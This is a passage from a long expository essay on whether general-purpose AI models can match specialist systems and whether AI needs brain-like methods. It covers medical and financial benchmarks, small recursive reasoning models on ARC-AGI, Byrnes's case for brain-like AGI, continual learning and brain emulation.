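| Boxes 1 and 2 match: 000, 001, 110, 111 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 differ: 010, 011, 100, 101 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
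| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The strategies necessarily tie over all eight arrangements. But if the player knows that boxes 1 and 2 always match, opening box 3 second is better. Wolpert and Macready say more generally that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on.

A related theorem covers learning from labelled examples. If every way of labelling the data is equally likely, any learning algorithm will be wrong on unseen cases as often as random guessing, which is half the time when there are two labels. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use this theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular domains.

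That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assumption that all problems are equally likely is false in the real world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd, since the world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the objection precise by asking how far a computer can compress a set of data. Compression works by finding patterns, and almost all random data has none. The chance that any program can shorten a random string of bits by at least k bits is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Most of the data that the theorem averages over therefore has no patterns to learn, whereas real data compresses well.

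Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields have similar kinds of patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks as if they were pictures, then trained networks designed for images on them. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. This suggests that a preference for simple patterns helps a learner in many fields.

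*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on averages, in which every learner fails on some task that a different learner could master. This counts against a machine that can learn literally everything, which is one of the ideas Goldfeder and colleagues criticize. But it doesn't show that the failures would include any tasks people care about.

The theorems therefore allow for specialists to stay ahead, since a system built for one problem can fit that problem more closely. They don't establish how large this advantage is, or whether a general-purpose model with far more data and computing power could overcome it. The work of Goldblum and colleagues, like AlphaZero, shows only that one learning method can serve many fields. It is harder for one trained model to beat the specialist in each of them.

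### The case for general-purpose models

One reason to expect general-purpose models to catch up with specialists is that skills learned in one field can transfer to others. Medicine, law and programming all require reading carefully, following instructions and keeping track of a chain of reasoning, so training in one can improve a model's performance in the others. A specialist model trained only on a small dataset from its own field may not see enough examples to learn these skills well.

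General models also have a cost advantage. The developer of a general model can spread the expense of training across millions of users with different needs, so it can afford a much larger model than most single markets could pay for. When it releases a better version, users in every field may benefit at once, while the makers of specialist systems have to improve each one separately.

Language also gives the model a common interface, so a user can describe a new task in words without collecting a dataset or training anything. Much expert knowledge is already in writing, so a model that learns to predict text picks up some of it.

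Finance provided an early test of these arguments. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built a language model with 50 billion weights and trained it on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the hypothesis that high-quality financial data would improve results on financial tasks. The model did well against the general models available for comparison, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month the paper appeared. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared the two with each other and with smaller models trained for individual tasks. All the scores below are out of 100.

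| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts about a particular company or topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 47 | – | 56 |
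| Answering linked numerical questions | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both had scores, with the largest gaps in classifying the tone of financial news and answering numerical questions. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain its lead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. They also found that GPT-4 outperformed the earlier ChatGPT, another general-purpose model, on nearly every financial task, so finance firms got a better model without having to train one.

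The small models clearly won at sorting headlines, finding names and identifying relationships, all tasks where the answer has to fit a fixed format. But their scores can depend heavily on the text they learn from. One model scored 83 at finding names after learning from documents very similar to those in the test, while a model built with the same method but trained on general text scored 17.

### Mathematics: from formal provers to language models

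The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems, worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, did on the 2024 problems.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. DeepMind first used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and used AlphaZero's reinforcement-learning method to learn from the ones Lean accepted. Mathematics in Lean has a clear score, as chess does. A year later, DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad with an advanced version of Gemini that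 worked entirely in ordinary language (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

| | 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025: Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42 (silver) | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | The official text |
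| Time | From seconds to three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit |

The two contests had different problems, so the seven-point gain is only a rough measure of progress. The later system also worked without translators or extra days, which is a clearer sign of progress.

However, the general-purpose model that overtook the specialists had received specialised preparation. DeepMind gave its 2025 model extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to study and some hints about olympiad problems. AlphaProof had also benefited from general training, because it contained a pre-trained language model. The formal systems kept one advantage, because Lean can check a proof automatically, while people had to grade Gemini's solutions.

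### Medicine: a disputed contest

Medical AI seemed to follow the same course as finance. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with ordinary prompts and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 then reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that showed it five worked examples and combined several attempts at each question. Medprompt did not retrain GPT-4 for medicine, but it used more computing per answer.

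Results like this don't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of model size and age. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns that the systems differed in design and scale of training as well. These results therefore don't show that medical training is useless.

A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this for ten medical language models and two that also handle images, and found that medical training brought only limited improvement overall. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether models can critically appraise scientific articles, found a statistically significant difference in only one of the pairs it compared.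 For models of this kind, medical training seems to add little to what the general model already learned.

However, doctors mostly use finished products, which add more than extra training. OpenEvidence, for example, is a large language model trained on medical literature that answers doctors' treatment questions with citations. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared it and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with three leading general-purpose models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools scored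 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did better on real questions from doctors.

One reviewer of the first version thought the general models' high benchmark scores might be real but saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and in the conclusions drawn from those scores (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They collected 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 practising US physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The physicians were not told which system had written each answer. The table gives each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all its comparisons.

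| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on source quality, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer. But the company supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and about half of the physicians already had an account with it. Its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which hurt GPT-5.5's ratings because its answers were usually shorter. Length can't explain the lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

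At least one of the two studies must be measuring something besides which kind of AI is better at medicine. Feng and colleagues also used some HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points in accuracy. HealthBench normally scores an answer against a fixed checklist. Practising doctors may care more about whether an answer is usable and cites a source they trust, and OpenEvidence has tuned its product for them. The studies also tested different versions of the general models.

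I think doctors' judgments are a better guide than exam scores to what doctors will use, but neither shows which system leads to better care. Spichak, a journalist who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, reports a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

### Features that predict which side wins

Specialist models do best when the task has a fixed set of answers and the developer has plenty of examples from the place where the system will be used. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion weights, trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It beat both a general-purpose model with about 7 billion weights and a specialised medical one. The larger models had more medical knowledge but had not been trained on the hospital's administrative categories.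 The paper acknowledges that this made the comparison uneven, but many workplaces have local rules that a general model has had no chance to learn.

General models do better at varied or open-ended work. *PsychiatryBench* tested MedGemma, a fairly small medical model from Google, on a range of psychiatric tasks. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but did worse than the best of them at writing treatment plans. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often beat general ones on the types of medical image they had trained on but generalised poorly to rare types. A specialist might therefore suit a hospital that takes only chest X-rays better than one that needs a single system for every kind of scan.

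A clinic that needs one narrow function millions of times may choose a cheap specialist even when a general model performs better. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above every medical model. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 5.9%, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. But *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on some image tasks, and that its smallest version cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

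Specialists should keep their lead longest where the task depends on calculations or data that ordinary language captures badly. A language model can't match Stockfish's search by writing out its reasoning. According to a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the models that work well for proteins are also specialised, although scientists hope to develop more generic ones.

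A general-purpose model doesn't have to beat specialist programs to use them. If it can operate a computer, it can give a chess position to Stockfish or a protein sequence to AlphaFold and then explain the result to the user. The specialist program would still do the hardest part, but the user would need to deal only with the general-purpose model.

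## Whether AI needs the brain's methods

Stockfish, AlphaFold and large language models work very differently from a brain, and together they do many things that once took an expert. This is good evidence that AI can become highly capable without the brain's methods. It leaves open whether those methods would still help, and whether AI needs them for things people still do better, such as learning a new career over many years.

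### The case against copying

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against copying the brain in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He saw the same pattern in several fields over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built what they knew about a problem into a program, and the program got better for a while, but then a simpler method that used far more computing power beat it. In the 1970s, for example, some speech recognition programs drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that relied less on such knowledge and did much more calculation.

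Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. A researcher on a three-year project has a roughly fixed amount of computing, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve results. Over twenty years the amount available grows enormously, and the methods that can use it win. He named two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton's bitter lesson is mainly about the contents of human thought, such as a grandmaster's rules of thumb. It has less bearing on whether to copy how the brain learns, because a learning algorithm is the sort of general method Sutton recommends. Someone could accept the lesson and still think the brain's learning algorithm is better than the ones engineers use now.

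People who argue against copying the brain also point to aircraft. A bird gets both lift and thrust from its wings, but the Wright brothers used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. Watching birds balance in the air did give them the idea of twisting the wings to control roll. Modern jets fly much faster than any bird, but none can land on a branch or find its own food. So a machine can surpass an animal at what its builders care about without sharing the animal's mechanism, though it may still lack some of the animal's other abilities. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel, while nobody has an equally good theory or measure of intelligence.

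In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, gives a reason to expect machine minds to differ from animal ones. Evolution, he explains, shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world and to deal with friends and rivals. Developers shape language models mostly by training them to imitate human text. They then reward the models for solving set problems and favour versions that users like.

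Karpathy thinks these pressures explain why language models have such uneven abilities. An animal faces many kinds of challenge and can die if it fails at any of them, so evolution strongly favours all-round competence. Language models don't face that threat when they fail at a task such as counting the r's in "strawberry". He calls them humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, though a confusing one, because they learned from things humans made.

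If Karpathy is right, developers might be able to make models more general by training them on more varied tasks, without changing the underlying algorithm. But he also lists differences in how animals and models work, including that an animal keeps learning throughout its life, while a language model starts each conversation with the same fixed weights. He doesn't settle whether broader training alone can make up for that.

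### What neuroscience has contributed

Some important AI methods drew on brain research. The clearest example is the convolutional network, a kind of neural network that made modern image recognition possible.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared at a particular spot. Others responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial neural network with layers of both types of cell. One layer looked for a pattern at every position in the image, and the next combined nearby results, so that a small shift in the pattern's position made little difference.

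In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a related layout to read handwritten postal codes. It used the same weights at every position, which left far fewer to learn. A detector for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights however large the image is, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image needs 784. The researchers borrowed the layout from biology but trained the network with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

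Reinforcement learning has a more tangled history, because ideas have travelled in both directions. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn when a reward differs from what they expected. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. In its standard form, the learner calculates a prediction error:

**δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)**

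Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner raises V(now) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative.

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice, worth 1, a moment after a light comes on, and γ is 1. At first the monkey doesn't know that the light predicts juice, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned this, the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and the positive error occurs when the light comes on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

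In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this. The cells fire at unexpected juice, later fire at the signal that predicts it, and go quiet when expected juice doesn't come. In this case, computer scientists had developed the formula before neuroscientists used it to explain the recordings. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013 learned with a version of the same rule.

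That system also stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them. DeepMind's researchers later compared this with how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, replays recent events during rest. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the method in the early 1990s because it made learning more efficient. When there are both biological and engineering reasons to use a method, its success doesn't show which led people to it. The transformer came mainly from engineering work on machine translation.

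Many researchers expect neuroscience to contribute more. In 2023 Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, set out a programme called NeuroAI in *Nature Communications*. They argued that AI has concentrated on recent human specialities, such as language and board games, and neglected abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Most animals can move through a changing physical world, pursue their own goals and adapt when something goes wrong. The human brain also uses only about 20 watts of power.

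Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skill of a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Researchers would start with simple animals and work up. This approach is a plausible way to find principles that current AI lacks, particularly for robots. But it is still a research programme, and its supporters have yet to produce anything that has changed AI as much as the transformer did.

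### A brain-inspired model under test

In June 2025 Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network with a design based on the brain. HRM attracted millions of views on social media because of its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Sapient reported a score of about 41% for a model with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles. (The exact figure was 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).)

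HRM's designers based it on the idea that different parts of the brain work at different speeds. They gave the model a slow part, meant for abstract planning, and a fast part, meant for detailed calculation. The fast part runs several times before each update of the slow part, and the slow part produces the answer. An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back in for further improvement, up to 16 times. A separate output estimates whether the model should stop.

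ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its checks in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 41% was larger than usual, but a model that had only memorised the public puzzles would probably have fallen to about 10% or less. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model.

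The researchers then changed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They replaced the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else alone. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned it. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computing power than the transformer, which may explain some of its remaining lead.

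The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first attempt than one trained with a single pass.

HRM may be brain-inspired, but it is a very narrow system. ARC Prize also found that it learned surprisingly little that carried over from one puzzle to another. Sapient had trained it on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 later used to test it, but not on the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that it must have seen in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without being trained again.

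Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then dropped the biological rationale. Her paper *Less is More* (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one small network where HRM uses two. She reinterpreted the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its working notes. The network updates its notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. TRM has at most 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won first place in the 2025 paper awards.

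Her experiments on very hard Sudoku puzzles help explain the improvement. Using one shared network instead of separate fast and slow ones raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.4%. How the model traced its errors mattered far more. In each round, HRM traced them back through only the last two of its six steps, which saves memory and is closer to what a brain could plausibly do. TRM traces them through a whole cycle of updates. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's more biologically plausible method into TRM, accuracy fell to 56.5%.

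But a later model brought back one of HRM's ideas. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, note that merging TRM's answer and notes into a single state had reduced its Sudoku accuracy to 71.9%. In their own tests, a model like that got over 99% of its training puzzles right but fewer than 60% of new ones, so it was mostly memorising. Their model, STRM, also has a single state, but some parts of that state change faster than others. At each step, every part follows the rule

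**new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output**

The fastest parts have a = 1 and copy the latest output. The slowest have a = 1/49, so each output changes them by only about 2%, and its contribution keeps more than half its original weight after 30 steps. The model reads its answer from the slow parts alone. An output therefore can't change the answer much unless the network keeps producing similar ones, which Glass and colleagues think discourages memorising.

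| | HRM | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Two networks, fast and slow | One network, with an answer and notes | One network and one state, with fast and slow parts |
| Weights | 27 million | 5–7 million | 5 million (Sudoku version) |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55% | 87% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% | About half a point above TRM |

The models' developers reported these scores, and ARC Prize's figures for HRM were lower. The evidence that hierarchy helps is also mixed. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence, or running the same network repeatedly on its own results. Glass and colleagues list several other studies in which simpler models did about as well as HRM, but also one in which a two-speed language model beat a single-speed one.

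HRM shows that a biological explanation can accompany a good result without being the reason for it, and that researchers have to remove the brain-inspired part to find out whether it matters. It can't show that researchers have nothing left to learn from the brain, because it borrowed just one loose idea about timing, and a version of that idea turned out to be useful. Recurrence also has a biological counterpart in the brain's many feedback loops, although engineers had used it for decades without needing that justification.

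The puzzles are also a poor measure of general intelligence. TRM beat several much larger language models on them in 2025, but Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a result ARC Prize verified.

### Steven Byrnes's case for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will fall short of human abilities. He expects a different kind of system, which he calls brain-like AGI, to match them. It would learn by the same broad algorithms as the human brain, but wouldn't be a copy of any particular person's brain. Byrnes hopes it isn't built soon, because he thinks that it would be very dangerous and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

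Byrnes starts from the fact that humans invented farming, science and computers with essentially one brain design and no examples to copy. The instructions for building that brain and the rest of the body also have to fit into about 25,000 genes. He concludes that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, probably a learning algorithm that runs across the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer. He accepts that nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories contradict each other.

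In his view, language models get most of their ability from imitation, because the first stage of training teaches them to predict what a person would write, and they output that prediction directly. By contrast, a person who hears an unfamiliar remark usually doesn't start repeating it in similar situations, and may ask what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language have even created one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua.

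Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which isn't imitation. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes argued that it adds less than it seems to. He cited a finding that an untuned model given about a thousand tries usually finds the answer the tuned model gets on its first. Picking one try out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), whereas he thinks the first stage of training supplies hundreds or thousands. He added that he doesn't work at an AI company and doesn't know the latest methods.

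### The dispute over continual learning

Byrnes's most detailed argument concerns continual learning, the ability to keep building new knowledge and skills after initial training. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) distinguishes this from keeping track of information. A 15-year-old can't become a world expert by carrying a better notebook. The expert's brain has changed over twenty years of work, and each new idea has made others possible.

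A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the model can draw on its context window, which holds the current conversation, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own notes. Byrnes doubts that this is enough for truly new subjects. He imagines a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. He predicts that even with a linear algebra textbook in its context window, the model couldn't solve tricky new problems or develop the subject further.

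His reason is that a transformer passes information in one direction through a limited number of layers, which limits how many steps of thought it can take in sequence to write each piece of text. A student can't understand eigenvectors, an advanced idea in linear algebra, without first understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A person learns each idea once and then builds on it, but a model with fixed weights would have to rebuild the whole chain of ideas every time it produced another piece of text.

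One critic replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. The conclusions from its last layers then return to the first layers as text, so its reasoning can continue for any number of steps. The critic added that reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations suited to how it processes text. Byrnes answered that these notes are just more textbook material, which the model will understand no better than the original. The critic agreed that current models would probably fail the linear algebra test but thought larger ones might pass. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run the experiment.

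Forecasts differ on how hard continual learning will be to solve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and memory will make an ordinary form of continual learning quite useful in 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough.

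Researchers are also looking for ways to update the weights themselves. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model. Byrnes doesn't think this counts as the open-ended learning he means. But a system that updated its weights well would answer his main objection, and its designers might build it without studying the brain. His argument is therefore a stronger case against imitation with fixed weights than for copying biology.

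Byrnes says the post doesn't prove that language models are unable to reach superintelligence. In the interview, he gave up his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", since they can keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He admitted that their current abilities would have surprised him. He still expects them to struggle with work that is very different from anything in their training data, such as using a complicated programming language that someone spent a year inventing in private.

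### How suddenly a new approach could arrive

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. He expects it to learn from far less data than language models need, as people do. This ability to learn from little data or practice is called sample efficiency. A person can learn to drive in a matter of hours, while he estimates that a language model trains on ten thousand lifetimes' worth of data. (He thinks the term undersells people, since an inventor may have no examples at all.)

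Byrnes also thinks it will need surprisingly little computing power. He guesses, largely from his views about what the brain computes and how, that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so this would be 2 × 10^22, or about 2 × 10^13 a second over thirty years of a person's life. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second, so Byrnes's figure is near the bottom of the range. If the true figure is near the top, training would take thousands of times as much computing.

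Byrnes also expects little warning before superintelligence. A brain-like system that learned from scratch might look unimpressive until its developers had nearly finished it, because language models would already do most useful things better. After its first impressive results, he thinks it might need less than 30 person-years of further research and no more than two years to become superintelligent.

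A critic of this forecast argued that a weak or inefficient version would come first. Companies could run it on the huge data centres they already have and combine it with language models, so progress would be more gradual. A second critic pointed out that evolution can keep an innovation only if it helps the animal that has it, which suggests that an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm should already be useful. A third person objected that engineers may not find the pieces in the order evolution did. Like someone copying a modern steam engine part by part, they may find that nothing works until the last part is in place.

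The evidence from board games is ambiguous too. AlphaZero needed only hours of training to go from random play to beating the best chess program, but earlier chess programs had taken decades to pass through the range of human ability, and AlphaZero's final training run came after years of research.

In his Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander replies to a different group of sceptics, who argue that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, a fundamentally different approach. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, but denies that it must therefore be far away. He mentions LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, not Byrnes.

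He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If A is the number of years since the last breakthrough, a simple version of the rule gives the chance of still waiting after another t years as

**A / (A + t)**

Transformers are nine years old, and modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is sixteen. The formula reproduces his estimates and also shows how long the wait could be.

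| Chance that the next breakthrough has happened | As big as the transformer (A = 9) | As big as deep learning (A = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Within 3 years | Within about 5 years |
| 50% | Within 9 years | Within 16 years |
| 75% | Within 27 years | Within 48 years |

Alexander thinks the breakthrough could come sooner than this, since the field now has far more researchers and AI may soon do some of the research itself. But the calculation treats any breakthrough of the right size as the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two or three, or one that is unusually hard to find, the wait will be longer. The calculation is a good argument that nobody can rule out a new paradigm within five years, but it doesn't give a reliable probability.

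Byrnes would agree that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to relax, and has said that even a 25-year wait would call for urgent planning. He and Alexander disagree mainly about what happens when the new approach arrives. Alexander expects companies to adopt it when language models stop improving, and progress to continue from the same level at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a sudden jump, possibly from a small group working on something that most of the industry has ignored.

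### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

ARC-AGI-3, with its unfamiliar games and no instructions, tests some of what Byrnes thinks language models lack. People can solve all of its environments.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |

Six months after the March result, it was no longer tenable to claim that general-purpose models are almost unable to work out unfamiliar rules, though that had been a reasonable conclusion in March. The improvement came without any company announcing a brain-like design. It fits Alexander's picture, in which current methods keep turning more effort into better results, more easily than it fits the view that language models can only repeat familiar solutions.

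Astra scored 99.9% in the set-up that used OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve its reasoning between steps. Its weights didn't change, so for problems of this size, good notes on its earlier thinking were apparently enough.

The scores don't refute Byrnes's central claim, which concerns much bigger problems. A player can describe the rules of a small game in a page or two and doesn't have to spend months developing concepts that depend on one another. The scores also provide little evidence about sample efficiency over a lifetime, since Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first game.

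Preparation may also account for part of the rise. ARC Prize keeps its test environments private, so developers cannot train on those exact games, but they can still build thousands of similar ones. Byrnes points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments. A model that had practised inventing and testing rules in many small games might do well on the test and still be poor at learning an unfamiliar trade.

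The linear algebra experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers would have to remove a branch of knowledge from the training data, along with everything that depends on it, and then see whether the model could learn the subject from textbooks and extend it. An easier test would place a model in a company with unusual software and compare its progress over six months with that of a new employee. Byrnes would expect the model to improve quickly at first and then stall as the job came to depend on ideas that were not in its training data. If better memory is enough, the model should keep improving.

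## How close brain emulation is

Building Byrnes's brain-like AGI would require working out how the brain learns. Brain emulation might avoid much of that problem, because its builders could copy a brain's parts and connections without knowing how they produce intelligence.

A brain emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or find that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation because it matches the writer's outputs but not the internal dynamics that produced them.

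### What an emulation requires

Building a brain emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity. Electrodes can detect a neuron's individual electrical pulses, called spikes, but usually in no more than a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers many more neurons, which researchers engineer to glow when active and film through a microscope. But it typically captures only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch many of the spikes. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

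Researchers also need the connectome, the brain's complete wiring diagram down to the individual synapses where neurons pass signals to each other. To get one, they chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

Finally, they need a mathematical model of how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, the voltage gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets if it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the rule at each time step is

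**new voltage = 0.9 × old voltage + input**

A steady input of 0.8 pushes the voltage towards 8, so the neuron never fires. An input of 2 raises the voltage to 2, then 3.8, then 5.4, and past the threshold on the seventh step. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. A wiring diagram doesn't give the values either kind of model needs, such as how fast a particular neuron leaks, so researchers have to estimate them from recordings.

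Zanichelli and colleagues assess progress in five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recordings | Wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards a chemical |
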